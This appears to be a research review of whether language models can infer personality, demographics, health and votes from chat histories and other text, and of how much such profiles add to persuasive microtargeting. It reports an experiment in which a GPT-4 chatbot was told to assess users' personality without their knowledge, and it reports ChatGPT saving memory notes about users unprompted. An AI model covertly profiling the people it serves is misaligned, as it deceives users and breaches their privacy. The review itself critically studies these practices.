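*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could infer personality from conversations with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 566 Americans to one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot, and each person sent it 15 messages. The first version was told to assess the user's Big Five traits without letting the user know, the second to get to know the user, and the third only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored each user's personality from the transcript, and the researchers compared its scores with the results of a 60-question test that users took after the conversation.

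The average correlation was 0.44 for the covert assessment, 0.22 for the getting-to-know-you chat and 0.12 for the ordinary assistant. Users found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat. The researchers also told half the users to use the chatbot however they liked and the other half to have a natural conversation, but these instructions made no significant difference and mattered much less than the chatbot's questions.

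The ordinary assistant is the closest of the three to everyday use. With a correlation of 0.12, it would place about 54% of people on the correct side of the average. But fifteen messages is far less than months of chat history.

In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each trait. Each conversation began with an open question, such as where the person would like to travel or how they had handled a recent mistake, and ended once the chatbot had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A second model read all 20 transcripts and scored the person, who then took a standard 50-question test.

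The correlations were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. The researchers had hoped for 100 participants but got 33, mostly young and educated, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness.

Participants rated the chatbot's profile of them about as accurate as the questionnaire's, at around 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves. The participants also knew they were taking part in a personality study. Some of the opening questions were similar to questionnaire items. One asked whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The chatbot was largely asking people about their personality, as a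 questionnaire does, but it took longer.

### Why the results differ

For each test, the table shows the average correlation across the five traits and the share of people that correlation would place on the correct side of the average.

| What the model read | Model | Questions in the personality test | Average correlation | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews about stressful and happy events | GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0.10 | 53% |
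| Chats with an ordinary assistant | GPT-4 | 60 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Italian Facebook posts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 0.17 | 56% |
| Getting-to-know-you chats | GPT-4 | 60 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Facebook posts from 2012 or earlier | GPT-4 | 100 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Covert assessment chats | GPT-4 | 60 | 0.44 | 65% |
| Twenty assessment chats | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0.46 | 65% |

The evidence is better for the questions than for any other single cause, because Peters, Cerf and Matz randomly varied the chatbot's instructions while keeping the model, the number of messages and the personality test the same. In most other comparisons between rows, several things differ at once.

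The length of the personality questionnaire explains part of the gap. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which reviews earlier tests, warns that short questionnaires generally produce weaker results, and the studies in two of the three lowest rows used only ten questions. But correcting for length would raise GPT-4.1 mini's correlation for conscientiousness in the interviews only from 0.25 to about 0.30, and would leave its correlation for extraversion close to zero.

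More text improves personality inference at first, but further text helps much less. With Facebook posts, most correlations came close to their maximum well before the models had processed all 200 updates. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, cut interview transcripts to different lengths. With only about the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With about 1,000 words, the correlations reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and using the full transcripts did not improve them.

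The kind of text may matter more than the amount. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score participants' personalities from short daily video diaries or from recordings of whatever was on their minds. The scores matched participants' ratings of themselves at least as well as ratings by other people typically do, and averaging the seven models' scores worked best. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such unconstrained talk may reveal more than answers to set interview questions.

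The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, reports a sample of just over 160 people and suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. That comparison relies on benchmarks from earlier research, and the study did not test it directly, as the release acknowledges further down.

Tests on text written by language models make inferring personality look much easier than it is. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026), models wrote life stories from personality profiles, and other models' estimates of the traits from those stories correlated at about 0.75 with the profiles. The first models were writing to express the traits in the profiles, which people describing their own lives have no reason to do.

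Scoring by category can also make weak results look strong. Zhu, Li and colleagues sorted the interviewees into low, moderate and high on each trait. For openness, GPT-4.1 mini put 49% of them in the right category, and 98% in either the right category or the one next to it. But a program that always answered "moderate" would score 100% on the second measure, because it would never be more than one category out. One of Meta's Llama models scored 100% on that measure for three traits, with answers bunched around the middle. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was at most 0.11 for any model or trait.

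Newer models have made little difference so far. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only 0.04 on the same Facebook posts, and GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 mini on the same interviews. Both mini models are small, and the best models of late 2026 might do better.

Training a model on people whose scores are known has made a much bigger difference. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found, in a large sample of written answers, that models trained for the task agreed best with self-reports and models without that training agreed worst. In their October 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviewees and tested it on the other 20%, about 100 people. In the better of two training runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness but stayed slightly below zero for openness.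 A correlation of 0.72 would put 76% of people on the correct side of the average.

The conscientiousness correlation is suspiciously high. It slightly exceeds the 0.69 expected between two equivalent versions of the questionnaire, which would mean that stories about fires and illness predicted people's answers better than similar questions would. This may be because the model learned to recognise which of the five original studies each speaker came from. Firefighters are easy to spot, and if they scored differently from students on average, spotting them would raise the correlation without revealing anything about individual personality. Testing the model separately within each group would show whether this happened. Even if the result holds up, a persuader copying the method would first need questionnaire answers from hundreds of people similar to the targets.

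## What donated chatbot histories reveal

A company that runs a chatbot holds everything its users have typed, often over years, including questions about debts, symptoms and arguments at home. These records give the company more information than Facebook posts or a single interview would. Outsiders rarely see them, but users can download their own, and a few research teams have paid people to donate theirs.

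Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. They collected the histories in February 2026 from people recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks. Age and country came from a survey, and gender from the site's records, so these traits are known even for users whose messages contain no clue to them. By contrast, the PersonalReddit test, on which GPT-4 scored 85%, counted only facts that a careful reader could find.

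The researchers first removed messages that Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "I am a single mom of two". They then gave the same model each user's remaining messages in date order and asked it to infer the user's country, gender and age bracket. The model had to explain its reasoning in two or three sentences before answering. For each attribute they ran this 20 times per user, starting with the first 5% of the history and adding another 5% each time.

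The filter probably missed some plain statements of users' traits. It looked for self-descriptions, so a question about a Nigerian bank or an Indian entrance exam could stay in. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which studied the same donations, explains that software had also replaced names and places with neutral labels, but its analysis still found conversations that seemed to name the user's hospital or doctor. If the filter missed a single "as a mother" in a history of several hundred messages, the model could read the answer instead of inferring it.

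### How much the model got right

Zaman and Garimella report their results as F1 scores, which combine two questions: how many of the people given a label deserve it, and how many of the people who deserve it get it. With the full histories, Llama labelled 237 people as women and was right about 181 of them. The sample contained 360 women. The F1 score for women is twice the number of correct guesses divided by the sum of the two totals:

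2 × 181 / (237 + 360) = 0.61.

The weighted F1 for an attribute is the average of its groups' F1 scores, with larger groups counting for more. A perfect score is 1. The table also shows plain accuracy, because it is easier to compare with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

| Attribute | F1, most common answer | F1, trained classifier | F1, Llama | Accuracy, most common answer | Accuracy, Llama |
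|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |

Llama identified gender correctly 10 percentage points more often than always answering "man" would have. For age, it was 12 points better than always answering "25–34", but barely better than a conventional classifier trained on the participants' vocabulary and writing style.

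The model inferred country best, although language explains some of its success. If all the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, a rule that labeled Portuguese writers Brazilian and everyone else Indian would be correct for about 63% of the sample. The F1 score of 0.86 also slightly overstates the model's performance. When the model places a Pakistani user in the United States, the score for Pakistan drops, but no other country's score does, because nobody in the sample lived in the United States.

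The model didn't need much text. From the first 5% of each history, about 21 of the median user's 427 messages, it got 59% of countries, 73% of genders and 43% of age brackets right. Among users whose gender the model got right and kept right, the median point at which it settled was also 5%, the smallest amount tested. That median excludes everyone the model ended up getting wrong, which makes it less impressive than it looks. A program that always answered "male" would also settle on the right answer for every man at 5%.

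More text sometimes led to worse inferences. Llama recognised 94% of the Brazilians from the first quarter of their histories, but only 81% from the full histories.

### Wrong answers with reasons attached

Llama's errors were systematic. It mistook 165 of the 360 women (46%) for men and gave no usable answer for another 14, but mistook only 56 of the 697 men (8%) for women. With the full histories, it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right bracket. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indians and 75% of the Nigerians, but only 53% of the Pakistanis. In its 200 failures on country, it placed 113 users in the United States or Britain and about 60 in India.

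To find out why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes:

- People who ask about programming, Linux or finance are men.
- People with advanced technical skills live in the West.
- People who write fluent English without local slang or currency are American.
- People with up-to-date interests are young. The model put users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger brackets.

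A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so the explanations don't prove that stereotypes caused the errors. But the errors are the kind these stereotypes would cause. A better test would be to remove the coding questions from a woman's history and see whether the model's guess changes.

Stereotypes can still raise the overall score. In a sample that is two-thirds men, "male" is a good guess when there is little else to go on. But this misclassifies people who don't fit the stereotype, and nothing in the profile identifies them. The prompt allowed only "Male" or "Female", with no option to decline, and the model's wrong answers came with plausible reasons. About one in five of its "male" answers was wrong.

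These errors would remove most of the value of personalising by gender. Suppose that in the tram example the faster-journeys leaflet suits men and the quieter-streets leaflet suits women, with the same effects as for commuters and retired people. In a population like this sample, a campaign that knew everyone's gender would gain about 0.7 points over sending everyone the faster-journeys leaflet, while one relying on Llama's guesses would gain about 0.2.

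Chat histories also contain a lot of text that isn't about the user. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 regular ChatGPT users checked 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own histories. They judged 77% accurate, were neutral about 7% and rejected the rest. One participant had pasted in a job advert while applying, and the system took a detail of the advert as a fact about the applicant. Another had asked for something once, and the system recorded it as a habit. Participants picked about half of the inferences because they stood out, and the system chose the others for their sensitivity, so the 77% figure may not hold for inferences in general.

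### What users say outright

Users often state personal information outright, so there is nothing to infer. Zaman and Garimella also used Llama to label the 1.24 million messages in the unfiltered histories, and it labeled 34.5% of them as containing personal information. The median user first disclosed something personal 14% of the way through their history.

The labelling was generous because the model was prompted to assume that users were asking about their own lives unless they clearly said otherwise, and that any question could be an implicit disclosure. For example, it labelled a message that mentioned the writer's ad blocking in Firefox as a disclosure about lifestyle and habits.

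Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used EU law's definition of personal data and found a lower rate. They collected histories from 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain, each with at least 100 conversations. GPT-4o found personal data in 22% of exchanges (one message and its reply) and 35% of conversations. It was right 79% of the time on a sample also labelled by people, so these rates are approximate too.

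The share of Karnam and colleagues' participants who revealed something personal also grew over time, from 60–70% in the early months to over 90% later. People revealed something personal in over 35% of exchanges when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. They also revealed more in conversations where they took up the chatbot's suggestion, but those conversations tended to be longer, which gave them more chances to reveal something.

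How much inference adds depends on the attribute. In the four-country histories, 8.7% of all messages revealed something about the user's job or education and 3.8% something about location, but only 0.5% revealed age, 0.5% political views and 0.1% gender. At those rates, a history of 427 messages would contain about 37 that reveal something about job or education, 16 about location, two that reveal age, two that reveal political views and probably none that reveal gender.

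Llama guessed country best, but users very often reveal something close to that anyway. Inference could add the most for gender and age, where it did only modestly better than always giving the most common answer. The company running the chatbot needs inference even less, since it may have asked for a date of birth at sign-up. Inference matters more to outsiders, such as a researcher or data buyer who gets the logs after someone has removed users' obvious statements about themselves.

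A persuader might also care less about demographics than about other things people tell a chatbot. Mood and state of mind made up 12% of the disclosures in the four-country data, and money made up another 6%. Someone selling loans would probably learn more from what a user says about their debts than from a correct guess at their gender.

### Search histories, religion and votes

Google and other companies have profiled people from their searches for decades, so chat histories may add little to what is already available. To test this, Zaman and Garimella asked some of the Indian participants for more data. In all, 212 people also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, and answered questions about their religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 general election. Llama then guessed each attribute from each source separately. These are the weighted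 F1 scores:

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

No source was best overall, and with 212 people, differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. YouTube searches predicted religion best because people look up prayers, rituals and scripture there. Even without those searches, the model could use the choice between Urdu and Hindi script, or between Pakistani and Indian dramas, as a clue. Income was harder to infer because well-paid people mostly search for ordinary things, while students look up luxury goods and expensive qualifications they can't yet afford.

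Many of these scores look high partly because the groups are unequal in size. The participants included 174 men and only 38 women, so always answering "male" would score 0.74 for gender. Zaman and Garimella give no such baseline for religion, education, income or voting. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of the participants, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same score the model got from the ChatGPT histories.

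The missing baseline matters most for voting, which would especially interest a political campaign. The model chose between the ruling party, the main opposition and another party. If the participants had split evenly three ways, always giving the same answer would score 0.17, and the model's 0.52 would be a real improvement. If two-thirds of them had voted the same way, always giving that answer would score 0.53, and the chat histories would have added nothing. The prompt's example of good reasoning is also weak, because it infers a vote for the ruling party partly from interest in the government's infrastructure projects, which a critic of the government might share.

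The result therefore gives little support to the idea that a chatbot can work out how someone votes from everyday conversations. But it doesn't rule the idea out, especially for users who discuss politics or for models stronger than Llama 3.3.

### Health, and what ChatGPT remembers

Zaman and Hoque looked for health information in the same donations, which contained 179,057 conversations after they excluded the users with the shortest histories. Using Llama, they found that users had disclosed personal health information in 21% of the conversations. They did not test whether a model could correctly infer an illness that the user had not mentioned.

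Much of the health information in these conversations is mild. The largest category, about 40% of the health conversations, is people giving their age, gender or job as background to a health or fitness question. About 16% described symptoms, and 8% mentioned something that carries a stigma, such as a mental illness, a sexually transmitted infection or drug use. The prompt instructed the model to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. A nurse or medical student asking about a drug could therefore be counted as a patient, and a real system that used the same rule would put the wrong illness in their profile.

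A disclosure becomes more useful for personalisation if the chatbot can recall it months later. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's original memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote short notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember an upcoming trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that builds a description of the user from past conversations, which ChatGPT then uses in new ones. A much-improved version followed in June 2026 that also updates stored information, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one after the date passes. Users can read a summary of the description and correct it.

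The donated histories contained 7,051 of the older notes, saved for 766 users. Zaman and Hoque searched the message before each note for commands such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors. Only 4.6% of the notes followed a command, so ChatGPT had saved the other 95.4% unprompted. OpenAI stressed on its help page at the time that users were in control, but also acknowledged that ChatGPT might save details without being asked.

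It is less clear how much of this was about health. Llama assigned 41% of the notes to a health category, but it also gave 82% of them the lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health information. Those figures can't both be right. In most of the 41%, the only "health" information was again an age, gender or job.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing complaints into permanent traits. In one of their examples, whose details they altered for privacy, a note records that the user has a persistent dry cough and a slight fever in the evenings. If nothing updates that note, it will be wrong within weeks. But ChatGPT doesn't seem to have saved symptoms disproportionately, since they made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4% of those in the notes.

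The background process may fix the problem of stale notes, but it is harder to study. By September 2026 ChatGPT showed users a summary by default instead of individual notes, and as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the files users download no longer included the notes. The tests OpenAI describes check whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passing of time, but they don't measure how often it draws a false conclusion about someone.

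### How ChatGPT guesses who is under 18

OpenAI openly makes one inference about its users. In January 2026 it began estimating which accounts belong to people under 18 so that it could limit violent, sexual and other sensitive content for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people talk about. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* compares the system to YouTube's, which also estimates age from behaviour.

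This problem is easier than the one Zaman and Garimella tested Llama on, because there are two groups instead of four and the system can use the time of day and the account's history as well as the text.

ChatGPT's age-detection system still mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. OpenAI concedes that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be some 12 million young people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system had placed in the teenage version.

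The 12% figure doesn't measure how often the system wrongly flags adults as minors, and those adults could easily be a large share of the flagged accounts. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors. The system would catch 88 of them. If it also wrongly flagged just 5% of the 900 adults, those 45 people would make up about a third of everyone in the teenage version.

OpenAI has chosen to accept some of these errors by treating users as teenagers when its system is unsure of their age. Adults can correct the mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside age-checking company. People whom an advertiser or campaign has profiled wrongly would usually not know there was anything to correct. The age estimate also limits who can receive paid messages, because OpenAI shows no adverts to accounts it has moved to the teenage version.

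## How much a profile could add in theory

If the same message works best on everyone, even a perfect profile doesn't help choose the wording. Otherwise, the profile's value depends on how much better people respond to the message that suits them than to the best generic one.

Let t(m, x) be the persuasive effect of message m on people with profile x, in percentage points. Without profiles, everyone has to get the same message, so the persuader should pick the one with the highest average effect:

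best generic message = max over m of E[t(m, X)]

E is the average over the audience, and X is the profile of a person picked from it at random. A persuader who knows everyone's profile and every value of t can choose the best message for each person and then take the average:

perfect targeting = E[max over m of t(m, X)]

The value of the profile is the second figure minus the first. It can't be negative, because a persuader who has the profile could always ignore it. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) instead compares a targeting rule with treating nobody, so its figure includes the generic message's effect.

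### Two groups and two messages

Suppose an audience consists of two equal groups. Message A moves the first group by 6 points and the second by 4, while message B moves the first by 4 and the second by 6. Either message, sent to everyone, has an average effect of 5 points. Sending each group its better message has an average effect of 6 points, so the profile adds 1 point.

Now suppose the persuader has to guess each person's group and is right 76% of the time, as Llama was about gender in the donated chat histories. The effect is 0.76 × 6 + 0.24 × 4 = 5.52 points. This achieves only about half of the possible gain, because random guesses would be right half the time and gain nothing.

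If the same message is better for both groups, as the faster-journeys leaflet was in one version of the tram example, even a perfectly accurate profile doesn't help choose the wording. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, call differences in response "actionable" only if the best message changes from one kind of person to another. This means that on a graph of response against a trait such as income, the lines for the two messages must cross.

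They illustrate this with an invented company that texts its customers one of two messages. Spending rises with income after message A and falls with income after message B. In one version, customers spend 24.5 on average after A and 26.5 after B, and matching the message to income raises the average to 26.9. In the other version, spending changes with income by the same amount after each message, but B is so much better overall (31.5 against 19.5) that matching adds nothing.

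### A trait that varies by degree

Most people fall somewhere between clear extraversion and clear introversion. Let z be a person's score on a trait, scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. One framing of a message moves the person by a + bz points and another by a − bz. With a = 5 and b = 2, someone one standard deviation above average moves 7 points with the first framing and 3 with the second. Since z averages 0, either framing moves the whole audience by an average of a points.

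The persuader has only an estimate of z, on the same scale, which correlates with the true score at r. People with an estimate above zero get the first framing, and everyone else gets the second. If the true and estimated scores follow a bell curve, the gain can be worked out in three steps:

1. People whose estimate is e have an average true score of r × e.
2. The framing they get therefore moves them, on average, b × r × |e| points more than a, where |e| is the estimate's distance from zero.
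3. The average of |e| over a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8.

The gain is about 0.8br. If b = 2, knowing the trait perfectly (r = 1) adds 1.6 points. GPT-4 reached r = 0.26 when inferring conscientiousness from Facebook posts, which would add about 0.4 points.

With a correlation of 0.26, the persuader gets 26% of the possible gain, slightly more than the share of correct guesses would suggest. That correlation puts 58% of people on the correct side of the average, and 58% accuracy in the two-group example would achieve about 17% of the possible gain. The persuader does better here because wrong guesses are most common for people near the middle of the scale, for whom the two framings work about equally well.

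On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the trait fully determines which framing works better. If the trait correlated with the better framing at only 0.5, an estimate that correlates with the trait at 0.26 would typically correlate with the better framing at 0.13, and the gain would halve.

### Messages that appeal to the same people

The two framings above are also unusually well suited to targeting, because they are equally good on average and each works best on the people for whom the other works worst. In practice, someone who is open to one argument for a tram line is probably open to others. Shchetkina and Berman derive a formula that allows for this, again assuming bell curves:

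gain = s × φ(d/s) − d × (1 − Φ(d/s)), where s = σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Here d is the gap between the two messages' average effects, σ is the standard deviation of people's responses to each message, and ρ is the correlation between a person's responses to the two messages. The function φ gives the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ gives the area under the curve to the left of that point. The quantity s measures how much the difference between a person's two responses varies from person to person.

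The formula assumes that the persuader knows each person's responses perfectly. If the persuader can only estimate the difference between a person's two responses, and the estimate correlates at r with the actual difference, s becomes r × s. The table shows the gain in points when σ is 2.

| Correlation between a person's two responses (ρ) | Equal averages, r = 1 | Equal averages, r = 0.26 | One message 1 point better, r = 1 | One message 1 point better, r = 0.26 |
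|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first row with equal averages is the earlier example. A weak estimate loses nearly all its value once one message is somewhat better on average, because it rarely justifies sending anyone the other message.

Having more messages to choose from improves the best generic message as well as perfect targeting, so a language model's ability to write hundreds of messages instead of two doesn't necessarily make personalisation more valuable. In Shchetkina and Berman's simulations, the gain from personalising sometimes fell as the number of messages grew. This happened when most messages were equally good on average and a few differed a lot, because a larger set was more likely to include one that personalising could hardly improve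 on.

### When the persuader misjudges the messages

So far we have assumed that the persuader knows t, the effect of each message on each kind of person. A persuader who is wrong about t can do worse than the generic message, even with perfect profiles. In the two-group example, suppose the persuader wrongly believes that A suits the second group and B the first. With perfect profiles, everyone gets the worse message and the effect is 4 points, compared with 5 for the generic message. With profiles that are 76% accurate, the effect is 4.48 points, so better profiling makes this persuader less effective.

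Learning t takes a lot of data. In the tram example, where ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing two leaflets with 1,000 readers each gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. To find the better leaflet for each combination of four yes-or-no traits, the campaign has to split those readers into 16 profiles, with only about 62 readers per leaflet in each. The standard error is then about 4.5 points, which is larger than the true differences the campaign is looking for, so many of the apparent winners could be due to chance.

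This happens with real data too. Shchetkina and Berman cite work by Smith and colleagues (2023) in which machine-learning targeting methods performed from 31% worse to 15% better than the best uniform policy, depending on the data available.

Intuition is a poor substitute for testing adverts. Stafford writes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, progressive campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters, who are less political. Published theories haven't helped much either. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether features such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger or a cited fact predicted which political adverts worked. In 38 of 39 comparisons, the result changed direction or lost significance from one type of election to another. If experts can't predict which advert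 works best on average, they will probably also struggle to predict which works best on a narrow group, such as conscientious 60-year-old Republicans.

A persuader could ask a language model to play the recipients and see which message changes their answers. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, a 2026 paper, argues in its title that a model's realistic answers don't show that it can predict a message's effect. A model might accurately describe what a typical Republican thinks of immigration but fail to predict what would change that person's mind.

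Another way to get t wrong is to measure which messages people like instead of which ones persuade them. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of British adults to choose between pairs of climate messages built from interchangeable parts, such as a tax incentive for green buildings or an opening about jobs. They used the choices to train a model that predicted which parts a person would like, and to build one generic message from the most popular parts. In a second sample, the generic message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to about 52% and did better overall than the messages targeted using the model.

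The targeted messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action. Messages people were likely to dislike lowered support more than messages they were likely to like raised it. The researchers conclude that this kind of targeting is more useful for putting people off a policy than for winning them over. Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's personalised messages about NATO also did worse than its generic one.

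### How differently do people respond?

The formulas don't show how large the differences between people are. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) came close to measuring the value of a profile directly. In 2022 the researchers surveyed more than 23,000 Americans online about either an immigration bill (the US Citizenship Act of 2021) or a universal basic income. Each participant watched one video advert supporting the policy or, in the control group, read basic information about it. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which advert would work best on a person with given characteristics.

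They then assigned more than 5,000 new participants to a control group or to one of three strategies: the advert that had done best overall, an advert picked at random, or the advert the model picked for that person. They also varied the number of characteristics the model used, from one to four.

Targeting by a single attribute, such as party, was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advert. This is a large advantage over a strong baseline, but it is relative, so if the best advert moved support by 3 points, targeting would add about 2. Adding attributes such as age, ideology and moral values brought no further benefit.

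Most of the advantage also came from one of the two policies. In a second study, the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to promote to each person, and the benefit was smaller still. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that campaigns without targeting may be wasting persuasive power, but that "it's clearly not mind control".

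The result about extra attributes matters most for language models. In many US states, campaigns can look up voters' party registration, so they may be able to get most of the benefit without inferring anything from people's posts. The other attributes could still be useful, because each one divides the training data further and noise could have hidden a small extra gain. Rand points out that a company selling products online sees who buys and can keep improving its targeting, while campaigns rarely find out whom they persuaded. A chatbot company might find this out more easily, since users often say in the conversation whether an argument has convinced them.

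### Presidential adverts

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found much less room for targeting. They tested 49 adverts from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people over 29 weeks between March and November. Participants watched one or two campaign adverts or, in the control group, an advert for car insurance. The average campaign advert moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

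Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, and people in battleground states responded much like those elsewhere. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic adverts than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no such preference. The researchers conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying for targeting, because an advert's effect doesn't vary greatly from person to person.

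Similar average responses don't rule out a gain from targeting, though. In the two-group example, the two messages move each group by 5 points on average, yet using the profile adds a full point. The variation in effects across every combination of advert and type of viewer is a better guide. When Coppock and colleagues divided viewers by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects on candidates' ratings was 0.15 points. That is tiny on a five-point scale, but three times the average effect. For voting intentions it was about 2 percentage points, the same as before, so dividing the viewers revealed no additional variation.

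This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. A small absolute difference can be a large relative one when the average effect is close to zero. People also knew much more about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by November 2016 than they knew about an immigration bill, so adverts had less scope to change their views. Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, so their study can't rule out a benefit from targeting by those traits.

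Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, replied that party was the only personal trait they had tested and that combinations of traits might matter more. Six days before the 2020 election, he showed each of 1,416 Americans one of five real anti-Biden adverts, chosen at random. He trained a model on their responses and nine characteristics, such as age, income and ideology, then used it to choose an advert for each of another 845 people.

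Targeting had no significant effect overall. But among 586 people who had no party and hadn't yet voted, it raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1.

These figures are probably too high. The 7.1 points come only from choosing one advert over another, yet they are about ten times what Coppock and colleagues estimated for seeing an advert at all. The subgroup was small, and the effect on voting was no longer significant under a different statistical model. Participants got a random or a targeted advert depending on when they took the survey, so the two groups might have differed in unmeasured ways.

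The choice of adverts also favoured targeting. Jacobs-Harukawa picked five that were clearly aimed at different audiences, with none likely to beat all the others, so different adverts were more likely to work best on different people than in an ordinary campaign. He also compared targeting with showing a random advert instead of the best one. He calculates that 98% of the effect on independents who hadn't yet voted came from matching adverts to people, and almost none from showing the stronger adverts more often. This doesn't show how the best single advert would have done, because a random mix includes the weak ones.

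### Finding a better generic message

Campaigns can also gain a lot without profiles, by testing adverts. Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. The average advert moved voting intentions by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and by 2.3 points in the 2018 races. After allowing for sampling error, the standard deviation of the adverts' effects was about half the average effect. This variation was broadly similar among men, women and supporters of each party.

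If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten adverts would on average be about 78% more effective than a typical one. The actual benefit would be smaller because a campaign's tests wouldn't always identify the best advert. But testing is still worth the money, since campaigns in simulations of a Senate race did best when they spent about 10–13% of their media budget on it.

This variation makes a profile less valuable, because a campaign that has found an unusually good advert has less reason to show anyone a different one. The value of targeting by party depends on whether the same adverts did best in both parties, which can't be inferred from a similar spread within each.

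### Other kinds of message, and conversations with AI

Outside politics, the most informative comparison comes from text messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. Shchetkina and Berman applied five personalisation methods to data from two field experiments. Personalising improved on the best single message by 4% in an experiment with about 690,000 people and 22 messages at Walmart, and by 18% in one with about 75,000 patients and 19 messages at two American health systems.

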